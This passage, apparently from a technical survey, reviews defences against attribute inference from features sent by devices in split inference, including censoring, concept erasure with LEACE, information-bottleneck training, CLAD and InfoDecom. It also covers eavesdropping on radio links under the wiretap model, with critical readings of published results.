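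The choice of layer also matters. Song and Shmatikov censored each layer of the FaceScrub gender classifier in turn. With γ = 1, censoring either of the last two layers before the classifier reduced task accuracy by less than a percentage point. Censoring the first or third convolutional layer reduced it by 45 points, to about 53.5%, which is the accuracy of always answering with the more common gender. With γ = 0.5, censoring a convolutional layer reduced accuracy by between 0.6 and 2.9 points. The loss at early layers is a problem for split inference, because a phone that can run only a few layers has to censor an early one. Censoring a late layer also left the early layers largely unchanged, so an engineer who later moves the cut towards the input will lose most of the protection.

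### De-censoring

An observer can also work on the features before trying to classify them. Song and Shmatikov call their method *de-censoring*. It needs no more access or data than the standard attack:

1. Train a separate network to predict the attribute directly from the auxiliary photographs. Its internal features, *z*ₐ, are uncensored and well suited to the attribute.
2. Run the same photographs through the victim's encoder to obtain censored features *z*.
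3. Train a small network *T* to convert one into the other, by minimising the squared distance ‖*T*(*z*) − *z*ₐ‖².
4. Train a classifier to predict the attribute from *T*(*z*).
5. Apply *T* and then the classifier to features intercepted from the victim.

(In practice, the method updates *T* and the classifier together, one batch at a time.)

De-censoring raised the observer's accuracy on FaceScrub identities from 30.23% to 40.37%, and on race in UTKFace from 53.28% to 59.38%. For scenes in Places365, it rose from 12.56% to 19.71%. The gains were smaller for text, and on the medical records there was almost nothing to regain, since censoring had barely worked in the first place. (The paper prints an increase of 12.24 points for FaceScrub, but the two accuracies differ by 10.14.)

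*T* takes only the censored features as input, so everything the observer gained was already in them, and the ordinary attack had failed to extract it. This is probably because a label such as a person's name provides little information about how to interpret the features, while a whole target vector gives *T* many numbers to match for each photograph.

On FaceScrub, de-censoring scored higher than the ordinary attack on uncensored features, which had scored 33.65%. This means the ordinary attack had underestimated how much the original encoder leaked, not that censoring made the leak worse. The same conversion might have extracted more from the uncensored features too.

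### Removing channels

A device can delete the parts of the encoder's output that reveal an attribute most, instead of retraining the encoder to hide that attribute. The output of a convolutional layer consists of *channels*, each a grid of numbers showing where in the image a certain pattern appears. *DISCO* (Singh, Chopra and colleagues, 2020) adds a small network that selects which channels to keep, based on the channels for each photograph, and sets the rest to zero.

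Training still includes a simulated attacker, but only this selecting network learns to defeat it. The encoder learns only the task. Because the two networks are trained for separate goals, engineers could build separate filters for race, gender or glasses and attach whichever one a service needs. They could also change the share of deleted channels after deployment if the server's network had trained with different shares.

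Singh and colleagues compared DISCO with two kinds of adversarial training on ResNet-18. On FairFace, a dataset balanced across seven racial groups, the task was to predict gender and the private attribute was race. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise smiling and the private attribute was gender.

| Defence | Race inferred (FairFace) | Gender task | Gender inferred (CelebA) | Smiling task |
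|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 82.4% | 72.9% | 91.6% |
| Adversarial training | 19.3% | 81.5% | 67.5% | 90.5% |
| Adversarial training with maximum entropy | 23.6% | 80.2% | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| DISCO | 19.0% | 81.5% | 61.2% | 91.0% |

DISCO beat ordinary adversarial training by only 0.3 points on FairFace, so that result supports training against a simulated attacker in general more than it supports deleting channels. Its advantage on CelebA was larger. With the maximum-entropy method, the attacker inferred gender from smiling faces more accurately than with no defence, the opposite of what the method is designed to achieve.

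These figures come from attackers trained separately for the evaluation. The simulated attacker's accuracy was close to guessing for all three defences, which Singh and colleagues warn could have given a "false sense of privacy". DISCO was also less effective at hiding attributes visible in the part of the face used for the task. When the task was to detect smiling, it reduced the attacker's accuracy at inferring whether the mouth was open only from 81.4% to 78.3%.

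Because the choice of channels depends on the photograph, the pattern of zeros can itself reveal something, as it did for the sparse face features described earlier. An evaluator should give the attacker the features with the zeros in place, so it can learn from the pattern too.

### Removing directions

A private attribute may correspond to a direction in the space of features. If a linear classifier predicts race by multiplying the features by a list of weights *w* and adding up the results, the device can remove that score by computing

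*z*′ = *z* − (*w*·*z* / *w*·*w*) *w*.

With *z* = (3, 1) and *w* = (1, 1), the score *w*·*z* is 4. The formula gives *z*′ = (1, −1), which has a score of 0. The score of *z*′ is also 0 for every other input.

After one direction is removed, a new linear classifier may still find another that predicts the private attribute. *Iterative null-space projection* therefore trains a linear classifier, removes its direction, and repeats the process on what remains. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) lists it among the early methods of this kind. Each round removes some information that the task might need.

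*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated rounds with a single formula. It relies on a theorem that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average feature vector. Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor's average score for a group is its score for the group's average vector, so groups that share that vector also share an average score. The standard measures of prediction error are convex, so within each group, the average error of the individual scores is at least as large as the error of the average score. Always guessing the average score therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor.

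LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible. Writing μ for the overall average, the new features are

*r*(*z*) = *z* − *W*⁺*PW*(*z* − μ).

The matrix *W* rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *P* keeps only the directions in which the rescaled features vary with the attribute, and *W*⁺ converts the result back to the original scale. Subtracting this result from the original features removes those directions, of which there is at most one if the attribute has two values.

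### What the linear guarantee leaves out

A feature can reveal which group someone belongs to even when its average is the same in both groups. Suppose it is always 0 for one group, and either +1 or −1 with equal probability for another group of the same size. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression, the usual linear classifier, does no better than guessing, but squaring the feature separates the groups perfectly. Even assigning every value above one half to the second group is right 75% of the time. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers linear scores trained with a convex error, not every cut-off applied to them.

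Large pretrained encoders leak in this way. In the study of chest X-rays and faces mentioned earlier, He and colleagues applied LEACE to the face features from all four general image encoders. They trained new attackers on one set of people and tested them on another. On the data used to calculate the erasure, a linear attacker's AUROC was exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new people, linear attackers scored 0.538 to 0.554, because averages estimated from a sample are not exact. Small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903. When the attackers also knew the task label, they kept 91.5% to 97.3% of their original advantage over guessing, measured among photographs with the same label.

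Checking these features for leaks with a linear classifier on the fitting data would always give a perfect result, however much they leaked.

Linear erasure can also hurt task performance when the private attribute is associated with the label. About 88% of the X-rays with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. An ideal diagnostic score, 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, would therefore average 0.88 in the first group and 0.11 in the second. LEACE forces every linear score to have the same average in both groups, so it rules out the ideal one. After LEACE erased the tube information, a linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated with a tube became harder to detect than untreated ones. A small neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

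He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. Patients with tubes can still score higher overall, in line with their diagnoses. The method needs both labels to calculate the erasure, but then applies the same formula to every image, so the device does not need the diagnosis.

| Features (RAD-DINO) | Diagnosis, linear classifier | Diagnosis, neural network | Tube, among images with the same diagnosis |
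|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.897 | 0.771 |
| TC-LEACE | 0.865 | 0.903 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE recovered most of the lost diagnostic performance with about the same leakage, but that leakage was still substantial, at an AUROC of 0.767. On faces, where most attribute pairs were only weakly associated, the benefit was too small to pass the study's statistical test.

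Another erasure method made the leak worse. It uses a regression to estimate the tube's contribution to each image's features, then subtracts it. Because tubes and collapsed lungs often occur together, this estimate includes some of the difference between diagnoses. Subtracting it shifts the features of every patient with a tube by the same amount, which makes these patients easier to distinguish from others with the same diagnosis. In an exploratory analysis with three encoders, a neural network's AUROC for this distinction was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the original features.

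Researchers have also tried to remove information that nonlinear attackers can use. LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), is meant to match the groups' whole distributions of features as well as their averages. With some settings, a classifier's accuracy falls almost to the level of guessing. Protection improves as the method keeps fewer dimensions, but this again risks losing information the task needs. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE, while a method that maps the members of one group exactly onto those of the other leaves nothing to separate. That method also requires the developer to name the attribute beforehand. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* describes the erasure achieved by earlier nonlinear methods as often incomplete and their guarantees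 as limited.

### Erasing during training

If engineers calculate a linear erasure once and then keep training the encoder, the encoder can move the attribute into directions the erasure does not cover. Eid and colleagues therefore recalculate their linear erasure, LEACE, every five passes through the data, separately for each task label, so that the encoder and the erasure adapt to each other. Their system, LEAPSC, also uses a simulated attacker and a penalty on the information sent.

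On CelebA, with smiling as the task and gender as the private attribute, LEAPSC recognised smiles with 86.3% accuracy, compared with 60.7% when LEACE was applied only after training. That difference seems larger than linear erasure has to cause. When He and colleagues trained new task classifiers on erased features from the same dataset, the linear classifiers lost less than 0.02 AUROC on average.

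The evidence that LEAPSC protects gender is much weaker. Attackers inferred it with 54.8% accuracy, compared with 56.9% for an undefended system. But an observer who knew only whether the person was smiling would have guessed gender correctly 58.0% of the time. Attackers could have come close to that by detecting the smile from the features and guessing gender from that alone, so the fact that both results are lower suggests that the attackers learned badly. Singh and colleagues' attackers reached 72.9% on the undefended features of a similar network with the same task and attribute, though those features were larger and had no channel noise.

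Eid and colleagues took care over the attackers, training new ones for the evaluation and, in a further test, giving a larger attacker ten times as many passes through the data. This larger attacker scored 57.2% on the undefended system and 53.5% on LEAPSC, which is still below what the smile alone would give. Their own comparison also casts doubt on the role of erasure, because the attackers' accuracy in that comparison was 55.3% both with the full system and with every privacy term switched off at once.

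One baseline in the study trained its encoder with gradient reversal. Attackers inferred gender from its features with 70.6% accuracy, far better than from undefended features. Gradient reversal either increased the gender information in the features or arranged it so that these attackers could find it more easily. In either case, an engineer who had looked only at the simulated attacker might have missed the problem.

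In LEAPSC, the receiver applies the erasure after the features have crossed the link. This protects the features from a third party to whom the receiver forwards them, but not from an eavesdropper on the radio channel, who sees them before erasure. Eid and colleagues leave eavesdropping to other methods.

### Editing hidden states

Retraining a large language model to hide an attribute is expensive, and a company that uses someone else's model may be unable to retrain it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Semantic State Editing for Private Edge-Cloud Inference in SLMs*, leave the model unchanged and edit its hidden states just before the device sends them.

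They used MiniLM, a compact pretrained language model with 12 layers, and ran the first six on the device. A small network gives each token's hidden state *h* a risk score, which determines an editing strength *m* between 0 and 1. The device then looks for similar but less revealing states, either elsewhere in the same text or in a store of 256 prototypes made from public text. It averages the best matches into a replacement *h̄* and sends

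(1 − *m*)*h* + *m h̄*.

A state stays almost unchanged when *m* is near 0 and becomes mostly the replacement when *m* is near 1. Training alternates between improving a simulated attacker and adjusting the editor to defeat it. Extra terms in the objective penalise unnecessary editing and changes to the model's predictions.

The experiment used blog posts, with the post's topic as the task and the author's gender and age group as private attributes. No author appeared in both the training and the test data. Editing made the private attributes only slightly harder to infer, reducing accuracy from 66.9% to 62.3% for gender and from 66.5% to 62.7% for age group. Topic accuracy also fell slightly, from 47.7% to 46.9%.

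Wang, Li and colleagues retrained the attackers from five random starting points, and the accuracies barely varied. They tested the risk scorer only against a fixed attacker, which could not adapt to the editing. In that test, editing the 20% of states with the highest scores hid gender better than editing a random 20%.

The attackers also received only the average of a post's hidden states, although the server receives each state separately. An attacker that read the states one by one might find a revealing word that the editor had missed, or learn to recognise which states had been edited. In the experiment with hospital notes described earlier, the choice of vector affected how well the attacker did.

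## Limiting what the features contain

Censoring and erasure remove attributes that engineers have named in advance. An encoder could instead keep only what the task needs, which should also protect attributes that nobody thought to list.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby and colleagues described this goal in 1999 as an *information bottleneck*. The features should contain a lot of information about the task label and little about the input as a whole, so training maximises

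*I*(*z*;*y*) − β *I*(*z*;*x*),

where β is the price of each bit about the input. With β = 0, an encoder could simply send the photograph. An ideal encoder would keep everything that helps to predict the label and nothing else. An observer who already knew the label would then learn nothing more from the features.

Engineers can't calculate either quantity for real photographs. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both with bounds that a network can optimise. For each feature, their encoder computes a mean and a standard deviation, then draws a random value from the normal distribution they define. Training minimises the average of

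−ln *q*(*y*|*z*) + β KL(*p*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *r*(*z*)).

Here *q*(*y*|*z*) is the probability that the task classifier assigns to the true label, and *p*(*z*|*x*) is the distribution from which the encoder draws the features of input *x*. The reference distribution *r*(*z*) is the same for every input and is usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each feature. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier.

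The prediction term, −ln *q*(*y*|*z*), is the ordinary classification loss, and lowering it keeps *I*(*z*;*y*) high. The compression term, KL(*p*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *r*(*z*)), penalises the encoder when an input's feature distribution differs from *r*(*z*), which is shared by all inputs. If all inputs had the same distribution, the features would reveal nothing about any of them. The average of this term is never smaller than *I*(*z*;*x*), so a low average limits how much the features reveal about the input, unlike a low estimate from MINE.

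For one feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the compression term is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

Suppose a photograph gives a feature a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The term is then 6.3 nats, or 9.1 bits. If training moves the mean to 1 and widens the standard deviation to 1, the term falls to 0.5 nats. If the mean also moved to 0, the term would be zero and the feature would be pure noise. The prediction term prevents this for features the classifier needs, because photographs with different labels must still get distinguishable values. Features that don't help the prediction drift towards noise.

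Alemi and colleagues wanted networks that generalise better and are harder to fool, not to protect privacy. In 2021, Shao and colleagues applied the method to wireless links, to their knowledge for the first time, to save bandwidth and time. Their encoder outputs deterministic values between −1 and 1, and noise on the link supplies the randomness. They chose a reference distribution that favours values near zero because otherwise the encoder could compress every feature a little and still have to send them all. Training removes features whose scale falls below a threshold, which shortens the message.

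Shao and colleagues measured classification accuracy and transmission delay but did not test attribute inference. Their loss has since become the usual one in task-oriented communication, and Erak and colleagues call it the field's de facto method.

### Why compression can spare the private attribute

Since *I*(*z*;*s*) can't exceed *I*(*z*;*x*), compressing the features hard enough limits the leak of every attribute. But private attributes take very few bits. A person's race, with four possible values, takes at most two. Alemi and colleagues got their best results on handwritten digits when the compression term was about 10 to 100 bits. Naming one of ten digits takes 3.3 bits, so between 7 and 97 bits could have been about something else. The compression term is an upper bound, so the true amounts may have been lower. When they raised β above about 0.01, the features held less than 3.3 bits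 and the error rate rose sharply.

The bottleneck also penalizes every bit about the input equally, whether it describes a person's race or the lighting. If race helps even slightly to predict the label and the lighting doesn't, the encoder gets a lower loss by keeping race and dropping the lighting. At β = 0.001, each bit adds about 0.0007 nats to the loss. Raising the probability of the correct label from 0.900 to 0.901 subtracts 0.0011 nats, so sending a one-bit attribute that improves predictions by that much lowers the total loss.

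### A higher price for the private attribute

Engineers who know which attribute they want to hide can add a penalty for it and maximise

*I*(*z*;*y*) − β *I*(*z*;*x*) − λ *I*(*z*;*s*).

This is another form of censoring, but it doesn't need a simulated attacker. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, start from the fact that the features depend on the attribute only through the input. It follows that

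*I*(*z*;*s*) = *I*(*z*;*x*) − *I*(*z*;*x*|*s*),

where *I*(*z*;*x*|*s*) is what the features reveal about the input to someone who already knows the attribute. Training can therefore reduce *I*(*z*;*s*) by compressing the features while keeping them useful to a decoder that receives the attribute separately. The decoder tries to rebuild the input from *z* and *s*. Since it already has the attribute, any space the features use to repeat it is wasted.

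Suppose the input is two independent fair bits, the first of which is private, and the encoder can send only one. If it sends the second bit, the decoder, which already has the private bit, can rebuild the whole input, and the formula gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits of leakage. If it sends the private bit, that adds nothing to what the decoder has, and the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

With a bound in place of each quantity, training maximises the average of

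ln *p*(*y*|*z*) − (β + λ) KL(*p*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)) + λ ln *p*(*x*|*z*,*s*).

The last term rewards good reconstructions. Song and Shmatikov print it with a minus sign, which is probably a misprint because it would reward bad ones. The distribution *p*(*z*) is the average over all inputs. Moyer and colleagues approximate it by comparing every pair of inputs in a batch.

A simulated attacker that learns badly can underestimate the leak, whereas this method reduces an upper bound on it. But the bound includes a constant, the entropy of the inputs that share an attribute, which nobody can calculate for photographs. Training can therefore reduce the leak, but an evaluator still has to attack the features to estimate how much remains. When Moyer and colleagues attacked features from US census records, they inferred gender with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for features trained with an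 earlier adversarial method and 67.5% for always guessing the majority gender. Task accuracy was 84.2%, about one percentage point higher than with the adversarial method.

### Five encoders with the penalty

Song and Shmatikov applied this penalty to five of their seven datasets. The table compares it with the censoring by simulated attacker described earlier.

| Dataset | Task accuracy, before → after penalty | Observer, no censoring | Observer, simulated attacker | Observer, penalty | Majority baseline |
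|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 84.33% → 82.63% | 32.52% | 32.00% | 26.60% | 16.00% |
| UTKFace | 90.38% → 88.15% | 62.18% | 53.28% | 53.30% | 42.52% |
| FaceScrub | 98.77% → 97.66% | 33.65% | 30.23% | 10.61% | 1.42% |
| Places365 | 91.41% → 89.82% | 31.03% | 12.56% | 2.29% | 1.37% |
| PIPA | 77.34% → 29.64% | 87.95% | 69.96% | 82.02% | 68.50% |

The best result was on Places365, where the observer's accuracy at naming the type of scene fell to 2.29%, close to the reported baseline of 1.37%. The penalty lowered task accuracy by only 1.6 points. But the baseline looks too high. The dataset had 200 images in each of 365 categories, so always guessing the same category should be right about 0.27% of the time. Dividing 200 by the 14,600 test images gives 1.37%, but only about 40 of the 200 would be in the test set. The observer was therefore still about eight times as likely to be right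 as someone guessing, and knowing the task label could explain only a doubling.

Protection also improved a great deal on FaceScrub, where the simulated attacker had barely helped. On UTKFace, the two methods protected race equally well, but the penalty lowered task accuracy by two points more than the simulated attacker did.

On PIPA, the penalty made the encoder nearly useless for recognising people, yet an observer could still tell whether two faces came from the same photo 82.02% of the time. The attribute may have leaked because it depends on a pair of faces, while the penalty's decoder works on one input at a time. Recognising people also needs more information than the other tasks, because there are many people to tell apart, so general compression hurts it more.

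General compression probably accounted for most of the protection in all five experiments. Since *I*(*z*;*x*) includes *I*(*z*;*s*), the penalty is β + λ for each bit about the private attribute and β for any other bit. Song and Shmatikov used β = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, so the penalty was only 1% higher for the private attribute. Their tests with other weights fit this explanation. Raising β made the attribute harder to infer on every dataset, although the encoder sometimes failed to learn its task. On Health, UTKFace and FaceScrub, raising λ also stopped the encoder from learning its task, but left the observer as accurate as before. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the reconstruction term dominated training, so the features kept too much about the input.

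De-censoring recovered less here than from encoders trained against a simulated attacker. It raised the observer's accuracy from 10.61% to 16.40% on FaceScrub and by about one percentage point or less on Health, UTKFace and Places365. Song and Shmatikov's explanation is that the compression removes information about the input in general as well as about the attribute.

### CLAD

Erak and colleagues object that the bottleneck partly works against itself. Information about the label is also information about the input, so the loss rewards and penalises it at the same time. Their system, CLAD, trains one encoder for the features the task needs, *z*₁, and another for everything else, *z*₂. It maximises

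*I*(*ẑ*₁;*y*) + *I*(*ẑ*₂;*x*|*y*) − *I*(*ẑ*₁;*ẑ*₂),

where the hats mark features after the link has added noise. The device later runs only the task encoder. No term refers to a private attribute, so training needs no attribute labels.

CLAD first trains the encoder for everything other than the task label. A decoder receives *ẑ*₂ and the true task label and tries to rebuild the image. Because the decoder has the label, *z*₂ need not carry it. Moyer and colleagues give their decoder the private attribute for the same reason. For a handwritten 7 on a coloured background, the decoder already has the label 7, so *z*₂ is most useful if it describes the colour and the handwriting. After this stage, the engineers discard the decoder and freeze the encoder.

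They then train the task encoder with a *contrastive loss*, which draws images with the same label together and pushes others apart. The system makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or rotating it, and sends the features of both through the simulated link. A small extra network converts the received features into vectors *h*. For two images *i* and *j* with the same label, the loss is −ln *S*ᵢⱼ, where

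*S*ᵢⱼ = exp(*h*ᵢ·*h*ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*h*ᵢ·*h*ₖ/τ).

The sum runs over all the other images in the batch, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose the first image is a 7, and the rest of the batch is another 7 and two different digits. If all three are equally similar to the first 7, *S* is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. If *h*·*h*/τ is 2 for the matching digit and 0 for the others, *S* rises to 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24. Larger batches give a tighter bound on *I*(*ẑ*₁;*y*), and Erak and colleagues use batches of 2,048 images.

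During the same stage, a third network, the discriminator, receives pairs of vectors (*ẑ*₁, *ẑ*₂) and learns to distinguish genuine pairs, in which both vectors come from the same image, from pairs the system has shuffled between images. If both vectors contain the background colour, the colours always match in a genuine pair and often differ in a shuffled one, so a mismatch reveals a shuffled pair. The other encoder is frozen, so the task encoder can prevent this only by removing the colour from *z*₁.

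In the last stage, the engineers discard everything except the task encoder, freeze it, and train an ordinary classifier on its features.

This process can miss an attribute if *z*₂ doesn't contain it, because the discriminator then has nothing to compare. The encoder for *z*₂ learns to reduce the average error over all pixels using a short, noisy message, so it will tend to record large areas of colour before a small detail such as a hearing aid. Like any simulated attacker, the discriminator can also miss connections.

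### Digits and clothes on coloured backgrounds

Erak and colleagues tested attribute inference on the digit and clothing images described earlier (Coloured MNIST and Coloured FashionMNIST), with background colour as the private attribute. Their observer was a new classifier trained on the finished encoder's features.

DeepJSCC, the undefended system in the comparison, trains the encoder and classifier together for accuracy alone. IBAL, the system from Wang and colleagues, combines the bottleneck with training to resist reconstruction. All systems sent at most 64 numbers per image over a link with a signal-to-noise ratio of 12 dB, so the signal had about 16 times the power of the noise.

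| System | Digit recognised | Colour inferred (digits) | Clothing recognised | Colour inferred (clothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJSCC | 97.96% | 79.16% | 89.28% | 79.52% |
| Bottleneck, β = 0.0001 | 98.01% | 52.12% | 90.02% | 58.03% |
| Bottleneck, β = 0.001 | 97.90% | 34.09% | 89.30% | 47.00% |
| Bottleneck, β = 0.01 | 96.93% | 22.96% | 86.98% | 23.55% |
| Bottleneck, β = 0.1 | 93.29% | 17.56% | 81.82% | 17.06% |
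| Bottleneck, β = 1 | 11.36% | 13.52% | 11.28% | 12.82% |
| IBAL | 97.63% | 29.86% | 89.15% | 32.06% |
| CLAD | 98.42% | 19.83% | 91.74% | 19.33% |

The ordinary bottleneck did protect the colour here. At β = 0.001, it more than halved the observer's accuracy in inferring colour on digits, with almost no loss of task accuracy. CLAD had the best task accuracy on both datasets and leaked much less than any other system with similar accuracy. In Erak and colleagues' results, the bottleneck at β = 0.1 leaked slightly less than CLAD, although they say that CLAD leaked the least. At that setting, the bottleneck's task accuracy was 5 points lower than CLAD's on digits and 10 points lower on clothing.

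No guessing baseline is reported, but the 13.52% at β = 1 is probably close to what guessing would give. Relative to that figure, the inference gain on digits was about 2.5 bits for DeepJSCC and 0.6 bits for CLAD.

On the digits, Erak and colleagues also repeated the attack at signal-to-noise ratios down to −6 dB, where the noise has about four times the power of the signal. For every system, the colour was easier to infer when the signal was clearer, and CLAD leaked least at every ratio. They tested the clothing only at 12 dB. CLAD also had the highest task accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of ordinary colour photographs, but they did not test attribute inference there and reported only task accuracy and their reconstruction score, the Information Retention Index.

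### How far a background colour resembles race

A synthetic background colour is much easier to remove than most human attributes. It is unrelated to the digit, so the colour can't be inferred from the task label, and an encoder can drop it without losing anything useful. Contrastive training helps remove the colour even without the discriminator. Two 7s on different backgrounds have the same label, so the encoder has to ignore the colour to bring their features together.

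However, contrastive training could preserve a private attribute that helps with the task. In the chest X-rays described earlier, detecting tubes would help the encoder group images by diagnosis, so training would tend to preserve information about the tubes.

Race and gender are also harder to separate in a photograph of a face than a digit is from its background. An engineer could repaint the background without changing the digit, but there is no equally simple way to change a face's apparent race without changing anything relevant to gender.

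The colour also fills much of the picture, so it is easy for the encoder that learns *z*₂ to capture. In photos of people, the closest equivalents are probably the wall behind someone or the lighting in a room. CLAD's results are encouraging for attributes like these, but a test on faces, with race as the private attribute and gender as the task, would be much more informative about the attributes people usually want to hide.

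### Spoiling the reconstruction

Many related defences limit information about the whole input instead of a named attribute. Among the examples of both that Deng and colleagues list, DPFE, TAPPFL and ARPRL penalise information about the attribute, *I*(*z*;*s*). InfoScissors penalises information about the input, *I*(*z*;*x*), and Nopeek penalises the correlation between distances among inputs and distances among their features.

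IBAL, short for information bottleneck and adversarial learning, belongs with the defences of the whole input. Wang and colleagues minimise

λ × (bottleneck loss) − (1 − λ) × (reconstruction error),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and a smaller value puts more weight on privacy. Training alternates between the encoder and a simulated attacker, as in censoring, but this attacker learns to rebuild images. It trains on different images from the encoder, since a real observer wouldn't have the user's data.

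Wang and colleagues judged privacy only by how closely reconstructed images resembled the originals, and did not test attribute inference. In the MNIST evaluation, they attacked the features with a single-layer decoder, the same design as the simulated attacker. A larger decoder might have recovered more.

Erak and colleagues also tested how well an observer could infer an image's background colour from the features. IBAL and the bottleneck at β = 0.001 had almost the same task accuracy, but the observer's accuracy was lower with IBAL's features, by 4 points on digits and 15 on clothing. Making images hard to rebuild therefore seems to partly protect an attribute that covers much of the picture, though hiding a small detail does little to make an image harder to rebuild.

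A high reconstruction error can also be misleading. If the simulated attacker outputs a photographic negative, the error is large, but a new attacker would learn to reverse the colours.

### InfoDecom

InfoDecom (Deng et al., AAAI 2026) is designed for phones that can run only the first layer or so of a network. The features from these early layers stay close to the raw image, and adding enough noise to hide everything in them would ruin performance on the task. InfoDecom therefore removes redundant information first, so the device needs less noise for the same protection.

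The device splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 frequency components, as JPEG compression does. Low-frequency components describe broad areas of light and colour, and high-frequency ones describe fine texture. The device then deletes the strongest components, which are mostly the low-frequency ones that people rely on to recognise a picture. The main setting keeps 54 of the 64 components.

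The encoder then processes what remains. It is trained with the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty on the average squared distance between the features of different images, which is meant to make those features harder to tell apart. Finally, the device adds random noise in an amount calculated to meet a chosen limit on reconstruction.

With the main setting, the classifier was 73.29% accurate on CIFAR-10. Without the frequency step, the same limit required more noise, and accuracy fell to 62.73%. This supports removing information before adding noise. Even with the frequency step, accuracy was still far below the roughly 92% that Shao and colleagues report for an ordinary network of a similar type.

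The evidence for the other two steps is weaker. In Deng and colleagues' tests, leaving out either the distance penalty or the noise changed the attacker's reconstruction error by no more than about 2%. The encoder can reduce the distance penalty by shrinking all its features, which removes no information. The noise scales with the features, so it would shrink by the same factor and hide no more than before. Multiplying the penalty's weight by six reduced accuracy from 73.29% to 59.64% but raised the reconstruction error by only 5%.

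Deng and colleagues define private information as whether a person could recognise the picture, "rather than a certain attribute". They tested only reconstruction, on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA faces, where the task was to predict attractiveness. CelebA also has labels for attributes such as gender, so they could have tested attribute inference on the same features.

The frequency step may do little against attribute inference. Deng and colleagues justify it with earlier studies in which networks still recognised faces and classified images that lacked many of the frequencies people rely on. An observer inferring attributes would also use a network. If the remaining components are enough for a network to recognise a face, they reveal the person's identity even when no human could make out the picture.

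## Eavesdropping on a radio link

Most of the attacks so far assumed the observer receives the features exactly as the device sent them. An eavesdropper on a radio link gets its own noisy copy, and some designers hope to use the difference between that copy and the receiver's to hide information from the eavesdropper.

A conventional radio compresses an image into bits, then adds redundant bits that let the receiver correct errors. If the signal is too weak for the correction to work, the receiver usually gets nothing usable. *Joint source-channel coding* replaces both steps with one encoder, whose outputs directly set the strength and phase of the radio wave. Engineers train this encoder together with the receiver's network, with simulated noise between them, so the result worsens gradually as the signal weakens.

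Chi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepGuard* that this robustness also helps an eavesdropper, who can recover meaningful information from the signal in conditions where a conventional system would fail. They tested this with three software-defined radios in an office. In one layout, the eavesdropper was closer to the sender than the receiver was and had the better signal. In the other, obstacles gave the eavesdropper the worse signal, but its reconstructions of the images were only slightly poorer. An eavesdropper with no knowledge of either network could train a decoder by feeding its own pictures into a copy of the device and recording the radio signal. This attack worked on two datasets of small images but failed on a third, Tiny ImageNet, where the decoder overfitted.

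### The wiretap setting

If the device sends the features *z*, the receiver and the eavesdropper get

*ẑ* = *hz* + *n* and *ẑ*ₑ = *h*ₑ*z* + *n*ₑ.

The noise terms *n* and *n*ₑ are independent. The factors *h* and *h*ₑ describe *fading*, in which a signal strengthens or weakens as its reflections off walls and other objects add up or cancel out. In *Rayleigh fading*, the usual model for a link with many reflections, these factors vary at random.

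Wyner introduced this arrangement, the *wiretap channel*, in 1975. Its central quantity is the *secrecy capacity*, the highest rate at which the device can send data without the eavesdropper being able to decode any of it. Bloch, Barros and colleagues, in *Wireless Information-Theoretic Security*, give it for fixed fading as

log₂(1 + SNR of the receiver) − log₂(1 + SNR of the eavesdropper),

or zero if the eavesdropper's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is at least as good. With ratios of 15 and 3, the device can send 4 − 2 = 2 secret bits per symbol.

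Secrecy therefore depends strongly on the eavesdropper's position. Under Rayleigh fading, the chance that the secrecy capacity is above zero is 1/(1 + (*d*/*d*ₑ)^α), where *d* and *d*ₑ are the distances from the device to the receiver and to the eavesdropper, and α is how quickly the signal weakens with distance. If the receiver is 20 metres away, the eavesdropper is 10 metres away and α is 3, the chance is 1/9, or 11%. At equal distances it is 50%. The eavesdropper's distance is also hard to determine, because an eavesdropper who only listens gives no sign of their position.

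A large advantage for the receiver over the eavesdropper does not by itself guarantee privacy. The formula gives what the best possible code could achieve, and there is no reason to expect an encoder trained only for accuracy to resemble such a code.

### Hiding the answer or hiding an attribute

If a private attribute is unrelated to the task, the device can leave it out of the features, so that even an eavesdropper with perfect reception learns nothing about it.

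Now suppose the secret is the answer itself, a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The device has to send it because the receiver needs it. If noise flips the bit 10% of the time on the way to the receiver and 30% of the time on the way to the eavesdropper, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the eavesdropper 70%. If both channels are equally noisy, both are right equally often. With a shared key, the device could flip the bit whenever a coin toss known only to it and the receiver came up heads. The eavesdropper would then be right half the time, however good its signal.

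Censoring and CLAD, the disentangling method described earlier, address the first problem. An attribute they remove stays hidden from every observer, including the server. Removing the attribute isn't an option for the second problem, so protection has to come from something the receiver has and the eavesdropper lacks: a better channel, a key or a better decoder. The decoder is the least dependable of these, because an eavesdropper can train a better one or copy the receiver's. None of the three protects the user from a curious server, because the server is the receiver.

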